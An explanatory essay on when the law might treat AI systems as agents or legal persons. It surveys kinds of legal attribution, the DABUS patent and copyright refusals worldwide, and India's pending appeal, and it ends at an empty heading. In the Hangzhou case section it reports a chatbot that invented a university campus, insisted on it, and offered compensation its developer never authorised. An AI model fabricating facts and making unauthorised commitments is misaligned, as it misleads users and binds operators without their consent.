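# When Will the Law Treat AI Systems as Agents? Precedents, Triggers and Forecasts

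## What it means for the law to attribute agency to an AI system

The question of AI's legal status is whether, and in what respects, the law should treat an AI system as an actor in its own right and not only as a tool. It comes up in patent and copyright offices, contract and accident cases, company law and, more recently, legislatures. Legal scholars have written about it since at least the early 1990s. It has become a practical question because developers now sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

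Most legal systems distinguish subjects from objects. A subject, also called a legal person, is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights or owe duties. An object can do neither, and subjects own it, sell it and answer for the damage it causes. A court or legislature attributes agency to an AI system when it treats the system's conduct as the system's own in some respect. A state can do this in several largely unrelated ways.

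### Legal persons and their bundles of rights

Natural persons are human beings. Juridical persons are other entities to which a state has given legal capacity, mainly companies but also foundations, religious bodies and intergovernmental organisations. Chesterman (2026) observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that nearly all of these are groups of humans, though India has extended the status to temples and New Zealand to a river.

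*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. The bundle usually includes the ability to own property, make contracts, owe obligations to others, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Different persons hold different bundles. A company can own a factory and sue a supplier, but it cannot vote or marry, and a child can own a house years before gaining the vote. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), by the former US federal judge Forrest, adds that American law has never had a single definition of "person", and that some people who counted as persons have had far fewer rights than others. A legislature could therefore give an AI system only the capacity to hold a bank account.

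Judges sometimes describe personhood as all-or-nothing. In a 2015 chimpanzee case, a New York judge wrote that there was no "in-between" position. That is compatible with the bundle view of personhood, because an entity either is or is not a person, but what it may do as a person varies a great deal.

The source of the rights matters as well, because "giving rights to AI" can mean two different things. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law creates juridical persons but only recognises natural ones. A court can dissolve a company, or "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind it liable, but international law leaves states almost no room to do anything comparable to a human being. Setting up a juridical person around an AI system is a policy choice that depends on whether the arrangement suits everybody else. Recognising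 a system as something like a natural person would rest on a claim about what the system is and what it deserves. Chesterman calls the first kind of reason instrumental and the second inherent.

### AI agents and agents in law

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "agent" for different things. An AI system is called an agent because of its behaviour. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells a system to plan and book a holiday. The system picks a destination, keeps to the budget, books flights and a hotel through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and whose acts can change the principal's legal position. For example, a broker who signs a lease for a client binds the client. This relationship depends on authority, which even very capable software can lack.

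In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled on whether a chatbot's offer of compensation bound its developer. A man surnamed Liang had asked the chatbot about a university in June 2025. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the chatbot made up a campus and repeatedly stated that it existed. When Liang proved that it did not, the chatbot's replies offered compensation if the content was wrong and suggested a suit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that the AI lacked "civil subject status" and so could not make a binding expression of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to express intent on the company's behalf. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains that Chinese law has only three kinds of civil subject: natural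 persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the ruling to mean that an AI system cannot act as an agent or representative. It adds that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The two grounds can apply separately, and the second may matter more in practice. If the developer had set up the chatbot to offer refunds, it is hard to see why the chatbot's lack of legal status should release the developer from responsibility.

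### Five kinds of attribution

A state could attribute agency to an AI system in at least five ways:

1. The system's acts have legal effect for someone else.
2. An office or court credits the system as an author or inventor.
3. The system owes duties of its own.
4. The system has limited personality: it can own property, make contracts, sue and defend lawsuits.
5. The system holds rights for its own sake.

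The law already allows software's actions to have legal effect for someone else. When a trading program buys shares, its user owns the shares and owes the price, even if no human chose that trade. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, validates such dealings without making the software a person. In Chesterman's comparison, a mistake by the program binds its user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Unlike a pen, though, the program can set the price. A rule that holds the user to terms no human selected gives legal consequences to the software's choice, and that is enough for the mildest kind of attribution, even if one regards the act as simply the user's. A judgment that held a retailer to a discount its AI agent had negotiated unaided would be an example. The Hangzhou ruling is not one, because the court refused to hold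 the developer to the chatbot's promise.

Crediting an AI system as an author or inventor would not in itself give it property or obligations. A legislature could amend its patent act so that "inventor" included software, and the software would still have neither. Forrest makes a related point that the early American refusals to credit AI systems were based on the wording of statutes and did not address the legal status of AI. A final ruling, with appeals over, that "inventor" or "author" in a statute covers an AI system would show this kind of attribution. In June 2025 the federal court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit over the training of the AI model Claude, likened the model's learning to that of a human author. Alexander and colleagues call the order startling, but the comparison was made in passing and did not credit Claude with any work.

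For an AI system to owe duties of its own, a court would have to find that the system itself, rather than its maker or user, had fallen short of a legal standard, and then give judgment against it. The Law Commission asks what that standard would be. Comparison with a reasonable professional may not suit a system that is more skilled than a human in some respects and less skilled in others. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were liable for its own crashes, an award of damages would be an empty formality unless the car owned something. Regulating AI is different from imposing duties on AI systems themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places its obligations on the people and companies that build, supply and use the systems.

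Limited personality gives an AI system the legal rights and duties of a company, or some of them. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats it as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability. Asset partitioning keeps the entity's property separate from its owners' property. Limited liability means that owners lose at most what they invested, so creditors and victims can reach only the entity's assets. A clear case would be a statute that let an AI system be entered on a public register with its own funds, and let an injured person sue it and collect from those funds. Alexander and colleagues would add that the legal person, strictly speaking, is the registered entity and not the software. They say the same of rivers, where the legal person is an organisation of humans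 with rights and duties concerning the river.

A company that lets AI run its business does not meet this description, because the company was already a legal person. Argentina's government has proposed a law for "non-human corporations" that comes close. But *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, who could lose everything they own.

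Rights for the system's own sake would be protections it held because of what it is. If a guardian sued in an AI system's name to stop its developer from deleting it, and the court granted the order because deletion would wrong the system, the court would be recognizing such a right. A law against mistreating AI systems would not by itself create one. As Alexander and colleagues note, animal welfare laws restrict what people may do to animals, but animals remain objects.

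Scholars dispute whether any AI system could deserve such rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, hold that human-like rights require a kind of consciousness that can ground personhood. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and, even if they were, would have the wrong kind of consciousness. Alexander and colleagues tentatively conclude otherwise about hypothetical future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities. They argue that the law would become less coherent if it kept classing as property things that people wanted to marry, leave money to or set free. This argument doesn't assume that such systems would feel anything. Hoel and Aguirre examine the case for company-like personality separately, and a reader could accept their view on human-like rights but reject their view on company-like personality, or the reverse.

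### Why the kinds need not come in order

The list runs roughly from modest to ambitious, but legal history shows that the law can grant some of these statuses without others. Roman law denied slaves any legal personality but let them do business with property set aside for them, called the *peculium*. A legislature can confer rights without duties, as Ecuador's constitution does for nature. It could also create AI companies while still refusing to let an AI system be named as an inventor on a patent.

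The jump from limited personality to rights for the system's own sake is the one most often mistaken for a natural progression. Alexander and colleagues reject the idea that company-type status is an easier first stage of the human type. Corporations in some countries have acquired certain human rights, such as free speech, without moving any closer to being natural persons. People used to AI systems with company-type status might still find further claims less strange, but this is a guess about public opinion, and no rule of law requires the law to move from one status to the other.

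### Sophia and symbolic status

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics. Citizenship normally carries one of the fullest sets of rights a state can give, but this grant had no legal content. It did not enable Sophia to bind anyone, own anything or answer for anything, and it gave the robot no protection against its manufacturer. A fair test of such an announcement is whether it would require a judge to decide any case differently, and this one would not. Chesterman calls it a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as in essence a chatbot with a silicone face. In the same year Tokyo's Shibuya district gave "residency" to an online chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy.

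### Where AI systems stand now

After surveying accident law, copyright and AI safety statutes, Alexander and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems are objects, not subjects, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Many places have not ruled on it. When an object does harm, the law looks for a subject to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a defective product or the owner of a dog that bites. An object remains an object even when a lawsuit names it as the defendant. The American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, let a court decide who was entitled to the casks, whoever their owners might be.

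The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the same position in its final view on harm caused by AI, published on 7 July 2026. Its starting point, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on existing persons. The taskforce also defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), so it evidently does not think autonomy alone gives a system legal personality.

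Classifying AI systems as objects produces awkward results. In a Florida case over harm allegedly caused by a chatbot, the chatbot's maker argued in 2025 that users had a constitutional right to receive its "speech", although the law does not treat objects as able to speak. The judge replied that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model were speech. Alexander and colleagues accept that such cases strain the law but think the classification is adequate for 2025 systems. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. The Law Commission doubted in July 2025 that any system was advanced enough to warrant it. Its doubts depended partly on what AI could do at the time, so they are weaker evidence about 2030 than about 2025.

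### Why a forecast has to name the kind

Whether the law will treat AI systems as agents by 2030 depends on what "agent" means. If it is enough that a system's actions can have legal effect for someone else, the law already treats AI systems as agents. If an agent must hold rights for its own sake, no court has come close to recognising an AI system as one. A forecaster who predicted in 2016 that some country would soon recognise an AI as a legal subject could have claimed success in 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to the robot Sophia.

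The Argentine bill raises the same difficulty. A report by the news agency EFE, published by ABC Color as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), describes the bill as granting legal personality to artificial intelligence, whereas Stanciuc describes a scheme that requires humans. If the bill passed with those human roles intact, one person would count the forecast "AI gains legal personality" as correct and another as incorrect, and each could cite the press. A forecast's probability cannot be checked against events until the question's resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no, specify which kind of attribution counts. The criteria must also specify whose act counts, since a bill, a patent clerk's entry and a final judgment are very different evidence.

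## Patent applications that name an AI as the inventor

Naming an AI system as an inventor is probably the form of legal agency for AI that courts in the most countries have considered. Nearly all of their rulings come from one campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American who builds AI systems. From October 2018 he filed patent applications around the world that named his system DABUS as the inventor. The applications cover a food or drink container with a fractal wall and a device for attracting attention, which the American application calls a "Neural Flame". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) described the filings as a concerted effort to overturn the convention that only humans can be inventors. Ryan Abbott, an academic at the University of Surrey, argued the American appeal and, as JUVE Patent reported, supported the British one. Thaler has made a similar claim in copyright law.

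### How the right to a patent starts and moves

A patent lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The right to apply for one belongs initially to the inventor. In American courts, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In British courts, it is the person who came up with the inventive concept.

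Many inventors never own the patents on their inventions. The right to a patent may pass to someone else, such as an employer or a company that buys it, through employment law, contract or inheritance. An applicant who is not the inventor therefore usually has to name the inventor and explain how the right passed to the applicant. The European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the European Patent Office (EPO) works, requires both. It gives the right to a patent to the inventor or the inventor's "successor in title". In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal explained that a successor takes over a right that somebody else already held.

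### Why Thaler said that owning the machine was enough

Thaler wanted DABUS named as the inventor, but not as the owner of the patents. "Machines should not own patents", he wrote to the EPO in July 2019, because they have no legal personality and cannot own property. He argued that who invented something is a question of fact, and that an honest applicant had to name DABUS because it, not he, had conceived the container and the device. He said the patents should go to the machine's owner, as other things that a machine produces do. He added that patents on such inventions would encourage people to develop AI, that the public had a right to know how an invention came about, and that without this rule inventions made by AI would belong to nobody.

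Thaler had trouble explaining how the right to the patent passed from DABUS to him, because if DABUS never had the right, it had nothing to pass on. On his first EPO form he described himself as DABUS's employer, and nine days later he changed this to successor in title. In the United States he filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. In Britain he relied on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing can also own what it produces, as a farmer owns the calves of her cows.

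The American patent office did not challenge Stephen Thaler's statements about the facts, and the British office accepted that it could not question them. So the judges mostly assumed that DABUS had devised the container without a human inventor, and asked whether the law could recognize DABUS as the inventor.

### The refusals

In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the leading American ruling, the Federal Circuit held on 5 August 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Federal Circuit found no such indication in the Patent Act, which refers to an individual as "himself" or "herself" and never "itself", and requires inventors to swear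 that they believe themselves to be the original inventor.

Thaler pointed out that another section lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that companies count as "whoever" when they infringe one. The court answered that a company's ability to infringe a patent does not show that it can invent. It dismissed his policy arguments as speculative and said it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. It left open whether inventions that humans make with the help of AI can be patented. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 April 2023, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reported.

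The British case lasted longer and divided the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Birss dissented in 2021, according to Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. Birss thought that Thaler had done what the Patents Act required by identifying whom he believed to be the inventor, and that the patents should go ahead. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 20 December 2023. According to its own summary of *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the inventor must be a natural person, and anyone else who wants the patent has to claim through that person. The judges also rejected the accession argument, because it assumed that DABUS was an inventor and treated an invention as if it were tangible property. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) notes that Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, said the appeal was not about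 whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable or whether the meaning of "inventor" should be expanded.

In a decision announced on 21 December 2021, the EPO's Board of Appeal conceded more to Thaler than either court did. It refused his main request because a designated inventor has to be "a person with legal capacity", which it took to be the ordinary meaning of the word. His fallback request named no inventor. The Board agreed that the duty to name one might not apply where no human inventor exists, and it thought it arguable that inventions generated by AI are patentable. It refused this request too, because the treaty still required Thaler to say where his right to the patent came from, and owning the machine did not make him anyone's successor. The Board left any change to the treaty's lawmakers, and added that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner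 of such a machine from naming himself as inventor.

Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), a blog post from May, reports a second DABUS appeal at the EPO, in which the board held that the treaty requires the applicant to name "a legally capable person". The post points out that the board did not write "human", and raises the possibility that an AI agent might qualify one day if some national law gave it legal capacity. That reading is a stretch, since it would also let a company be an inventor. But it does link inventorship to legal personality, which are otherwise separate questions. Under the EPO's wording, a country that gave AI systems limited personality could reopen the inventorship question without any change to the patent treaty.

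Other countries also refused to accept an AI as an inventor. The High Court of New Zealand did so on 17 March 2023. In South Korea, the Seoul High Court upheld a lower court's refusal on 16 May 2024; the Korean statute gives the right to a patent to a "person" who makes an invention. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court followed on 30 January 2025, reasoning that the Japanese Patent Act presupposes a natural person as inventor. Canada's Patent Appeal Board refused in June 2025. Mondaq reported that Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025, arguing that the Commissioner should have read the Patent Act in light of technological change.

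### Naming Thaler instead

Germany and Switzerland refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but still let the application go forward. After the German patent office rejected Thaler's application, he appealed to the Federal Patent Court and proposed several alternatives. One was to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In *DABUS* (2024), decided on 11 June, the German Federal Court of Justice accepted that version over the objection of the patent office's president. It thought the addition made it clear enough that DABUS was a means Thaler had used and not a co-inventor. It rejected a version that named Thaler but stated in the description that an AI had created the invention, because that cast doubt on who the inventor was.

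Under Germany's generous rule, a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result is enough for inventorship, even if it was not inventive on its own. The court left open whether merely making or owning the AI system is enough, or whether the person must have trained it, started the search or picked out the result.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached much the same conclusion on 26 June 2025. After a public hearing, it had asked Thaler for more evidence, and he supplied a statement on how DABUS had been made to produce the invention. According to the court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI's processing, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for protection. The judges sent the application back for examination with Thaler as the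 inventor.

The same move failed in Britain. Two days after losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor on a related application, while still acknowledging that DABUS had conceived the invention. A hearing officer refused it because there was "clear evidence on file that Dr Thaler has never believed he is the inventor", as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) quotes. Thaler told the High Court that the law had been unsettled when he filed and that he was entitled to change his belief once the Supreme Court had ruled, Pinsent Masons reported, but the court did not accept this.

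The British and German outcomes differ because the two systems check different things. British law requires the applicant to name the person they believe to be the inventor, and Thaler had said for five years that he was not the inventor. The German court held that the patent office is not, in principle, responsible for checking whether the named inventor is the right one. An applicant who was not campaigning for AI inventorship would have named a human from the start, and in most cases no examiner would have questioned it.

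### South Africa and Australia

South Africa is the only country to have issued a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office published the grant, for a food container, in July 2021. The office checks that the papers are in order, without substantive examination, and leaves everything else, including whether the invention is new, to any later challenge in court. It published no reasons for the grant, and no South African judge has had to decide whether naming DABUS was lawful. The Federal Circuit briefly dismissed Thaler's reliance on the grant, observing that a foreign office had not been interpreting the American statute. The grant is therefore very weak evidence of how the law treats AI.

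Thaler had a short-lived win in Australia. On 30 July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor under the Patents Act. The Act does not define "inventor", and Beach treated it as an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "computer", which can describe a person or a thing that does the job. He thought this reading reflected how some inventions are now made and served the Act's aim of promoting innovation. On title, he found it at least arguable that Thaler derived the invention from DABUS because he owned and controlled the system, much as property owners are entitled to what their property produces. Beach did not grant a patent but sent the application back to the patent office for reconsideration.

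Five judges of the same court, sitting as the Full Court, unanimously reversed Beach's decision on 13 April 2022. Beach had started from the ordinary word "inventor", but they started from the history and structure of patent legislation, in which the right to a patent had always originated in a human being's mental effort. The section that lists who may receive a patent starts with the inventor, and everyone else on the list must have a link to that person, so without a human inventor nobody is entitled to a patent. The judges also noted that, because the parties had agreed that DABUS was the inventor, nobody had looked into whether a human had invented the container. Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in November 2022, and Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* called the refusal the end of the road for the application.

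Reports from the months in between still circulate. Digital Watch's *European Patent Office confirms decision that AI cannot be considered inventor* lists Australia and South Africa as successes for Thaler, which was correct when the EPO ruled but outdated four months later.

### What the decisions turned on

The table gives the highest decision reached in each place, with the overturned Australian judgment and the second EPO appeal added.

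| Jurisdiction | Body | Date | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office | July 2021 | Patent with DABUS as inventor | No reasons; check of formalities only |
| Australia | Federal Court, one judge | 30 July 2021 | AI inventor accepted | Statutory text and policy |
| European Patent Office | Legal Board of Appeal | 21 December 2021 | Refusal | Treaty text; transfer of title |
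| Australia | Federal Court, Full Court | 13 April 2022 | Reversal; refusal | Statutory text; transfer of title |
| United States | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | 5 August 2022 | Refusal | Statutory text |
| New Zealand | High Court | 17 March 2023 | Refusal | Statutory text |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court | 20 December 2023 | Refusal | Statutory text; transfer of title |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court | 16 May 2024 | Refusal | Statutory text |
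| Germany | Federal Court of Justice | 11 June 2024 | Refusal of DABUS; Thaler accepted | Statutory text |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court | 30 January 2025 | Refusal | Statutory text |
| Canada | Patent Appeal Board | June 2025 | Refusal; appeal filed | Statutory text |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court | 26 June 2025 | Refusal of DABUS; Thaler accepted | Statutory text |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal | Reported May 2026 | Refusal | Treaty text |

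All eleven refusals rest on the wording of a statute or treaty, and three also rest on the lack of a legal basis for title to pass from the AI to Thaler. None rests on a judgment that naming a machine as the inventor would be bad policy. Only Beach's decision relied on policy, and it favoured Thaler.

No court decided, after hearing evidence on both sides, whether DABUS had invented anything, but at least two commented on whether machines in general can invent. The German Federal Court of Justice wrote that, on the current state of science, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. In *B-2532/2024* (2025), the Swiss Federal Administrative Court reported a widespread view that AI systems cannot yet recognise problems and develop solutions without a human contribution. Both courts used this point to show that there would always be a human to name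 as inventor, and both cited a 2019 study by Noam Shemtov. Unlike the courts' interpretation of "inventor", this part of the reasoning can go out of date. The Swiss judges acknowledged that the human contribution becomes harder to find as systems become more autonomous.

### The American guidance on AI-assisted inventions

Far more applicants want to know whether they can still name themselves as inventors after using an AI than want to name the AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued on 28 November 2025, tells examiners to treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. A system may "provide services and generate ideas" without becoming an inventor. Examiners are to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor or joint inventor, including applications for design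 and plant patents.

The notice withdrew guidance from February 2024 that had relied on the *Pannu* factors, the test courts use to decide which of several people count as joint inventors. The test, named after a 1998 case, requires, among other things, that each person made a significant contribution. The office now says that the test does not apply to one person working with an AI, because the AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. Instead, that person must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind and not just a general goal or research plan.

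For somebody working alone with a capable system, this test looks harder to meet than the 2024 one, because it requires a complete idea rather than a significant contribution. In practice it may well be easier, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see a change of administration but not of law, with examiners encouraged to read the same cases more flexibly and in favour of granting patents.

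Legal challenges are more likely to arise in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the guidance does not bind judges and that none has yet ruled on its approach. Companies accused of infringement may start arguing that a patent is invalid because no human conceived the invention. Drawing on the case *Fortress Iron*, the firm also warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent. It advises keeping records of the prompts. A request to search the genetic data of particular cancer patients for genes that meet stated conditions would help show that the idea was human, while a request to find any possible therapy in all cancer data would not, unless the person then did creative work in selecting or testing the results.

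Applicants often claim "priority" from an earlier foreign application, which lets them keep its filing date. Under the guidance, the American office also will not accept such a claim if the foreign application names an AI as its only inventor. A South African filing like Thaler's therefore could not secure an earlier date in the United States.

### One claimant and similar statutes

The thirteen decisions in eleven jurisdictions are closer to one experiment that Thaler's team repeated than to thirteen independent ones. Each involved the same claimant, the same two inventions, and facts from Thaler's own statements, which the offices had little reason or power to dispute. The statutes are also similar. Germany's patent law closely tracks the European Patent Convention, and Switzerland introduced its rules on naming inventors in 1954 to carry out an article of the Paris Convention, an international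 treaty on industrial property. The judges also read each other's rulings. The German Federal Court of Justice cited the British, Australian, American and New Zealand judgments and the EPO's decision. A forecaster who treated the refusals as eleven independent failures would be far too confident about the next case.

Judges in the Thaler cases, in both common-law and civil-law countries, almost all read "inventor" as a human being or at least a legally capable person, even with the facts conceded in Thaler's favour. Several said that any change was for lawmakers. I expect that reading to hold as long as the statutes keep their present wording, however good AI systems get. There is also little commercial pressure to change it while applicants can name a human and proceed. In 2021 the European Patent Office's Board said it knew of no application unrelated to Thaler's that had raised the issue.

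A more independent test would need a different sort of dispute, most likely an American infringement suit in which the defendant argues that the named human only typed a prompt. The judge would then have to hear evidence on who or what conceived the invention, which has so far been unnecessary in Thaler's cases because the facts were agreed. A finding that the machine did the inventing would support Thaler's account of the facts but might still hurt him, because it would leave the patent with no legally recognized inventor.

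## Copyright claims that name an AI as the author

Thaler also took his campaign to copyright offices, this time with one picture instead of two inventions. Copyright gives the author of a text, picture or piece of music control over copying it, usually for decades. Unlike a patent, it needs no application. In the United States the author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and registering it with the US Copyright Office matters mainly because American authors generally must do so before they can sue over copying. Most people who publish pictures made with AI therefore never have to tell an official who the author was.

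### The refusal to register the picture

In May 2019 Thaler applied to register the picture "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed a program called the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human being had created it. Thaler asked twice for reconsideration, and both times he confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He argued that the human-author rule was unconstitutional and that court decisions from the Gilded Age could not settle a question about computers. The Office's Review Board accepted his account of how the picture was made and refused again.

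A federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2023 and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". Thaler had by then begun to argue that he had made the picture himself by instructing and directing the program. The judge held that he had given up that argument by telling the Office the opposite. He wrote only one sentence on the point on appeal, and the appeal judges said they could not consider it. The case therefore covers only works whose sole declared author is a machine. It did not decide whether Thaler would have qualified as the author if he had named himself in 2019.

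### Why the appeal court read "author" as human

Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) works from what the rest of the Act takes for granted about authors:

- **Ownership.** A copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property.
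- **Lifespan.** Protection normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life to measure.
- **Heirs.** When an author dies, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren take over the author's right to end earlier transfers of the copyright. A machine has no family.
- **Signature.** A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature, which a machine has no legal capacity to give.

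Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, added that the Act refers to authors' nationality and domicile and to the shared intention of joint authors, and that it treats machines throughout as things people own and repair.

Each of these points proves little on its own, since many human authors die childless. The court conceded this, noting that married women in the nineteenth century wrote protected books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. It argued that the provisions together make sense only if authors are human. If a program gained the power to own property, that would therefore remove one of the court's reasons but not change its conclusion. Under the European Patent Office's rule on inventors, by contrast, legal personality for AI systems could reopen the question of whether they can be inventors.

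The judges also relied on history to work out what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. The Copyright Office had stated in writing since 1973 that an author must be human, and a commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer was "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that did only what people directed it to do. That description fits AI systems in 2026 poorly, but improvements in AI do not change what Congress meant then.

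Thaler's best argument was that American law already recognises authors that are not human. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees create, so companies and governments can be authors. Thaler said the Creativity Machine was his employee. The Review Board answered that the two had no contract. According to the district court, the rule applies only if there is a copyright for the employer to claim, and the machine's picture never had one. The appeal court relied on the word "considered". Because Congress did not write that the employer *is* the author, the court read the rule as passing on authorship that began with a human being. That is a lot to infer from one word, but it does explain why a company can be an author when a machine can't, since a human employee created the company's work.

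The court left the policy arguments to Congress, remarking that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that any that did could be dealt with later. It also declined to decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", itself requires authors to be human. The Copyright Office says it does. If the Office is right, Congress could not use its copyright power to make a machine an author.

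### The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case

Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 9 October 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026) shows that the government at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response anyway, which usually means that at least one justice wanted to know more. The government filed its brief in January. Crouch's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) describes the brief as restrained because it relied on the statute's text, avoided arguments about innovation and left open the harder questions about people who work with AI. The government also argued that the ruling did not conflict with any other appeal court's decision, as PetaPixel's *Department of Justice Urges Supreme Court Not to Hear AI Image Authorship* (2026) reported. Outsiders on both sides of the authorship debate wanted an answer. One argued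 in a brief, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), that continued silence was "no longer helpful". The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case did not decide who was right. The Court has held for about a century that refusing review expresses no opinion on the merits. It takes a case only if four of its nine justices vote to hear it, and it rejects the great majority of petitions. It looks above all for questions on which appeal courts disagree. Because the Court gave no reasons, we can't tell whether the justices thought the ruling correct, the question premature, or Thaler's case a bad one in which to answer it. His petition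 was easy to turn down on other grounds, since no appeal court had disagreed and he had conceded the facts that make the question hard in practice.

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling standing but "unaddressed by the Supreme Court", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) puts it. Other appeals courts can still disagree, but they probably won't, because the Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that authors must be human and the Ninth Circuit ruled out animals in the monkey selfie case. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) calls the point apparently settled. That is fair as a prediction, but it depends on lower courts agreeing with each other.

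### The pending appeal in India

Thaler's claim is still pending in India, where the statute is different. Section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied to register the same picture there, this time with DABUS as the author. According to *Who owns the machine's imagination?* (Mishra, 2026), the application had been waiting for about four years when a court told the Copyright Office in April 2026 to proceed with it.

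The Office ruled in August. Thaler had explained that he trained DABUS on his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and that it then produced the picture without a text prompt or human intervention. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that the Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, found that Thaler, not DABUS, was the person who caused the picture to exist, because he had designed the system's architecture, chosen its training method and supplied its inputs. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", the Registrar wrote. He also rejected a comparison with companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as persons, because no law gives DABUS that standing.

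The Registrar accepted that the picture was original enough for copyright but did not register it because of the author named on the form. Thaler would not amend the form unconditionally, and the Registrar left open remedies based on corrected details. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court issued notice on Thaler's appeal on 26 November 2026 and listed the next hearing for March 2027. Issuing notice only calls on the other side to respond, so it is little indication of who will win. To succeed, Thaler has to get round the word "person", and a judge who wanted the picture protected could agree with the Registrar that the person is Thaler.

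Mishra reports that India's Copyright Office earlier registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author of an artwork with its user, Ankit Sahni, but soon withdrew the tool's status after scrutiny, leaving Sahni as sole author. Sahni is now one of Thaler's advocates in Delhi. Like the South African patent, the registration is evidence of what an office can approve without close examination.

### Crediting the person behind the machine

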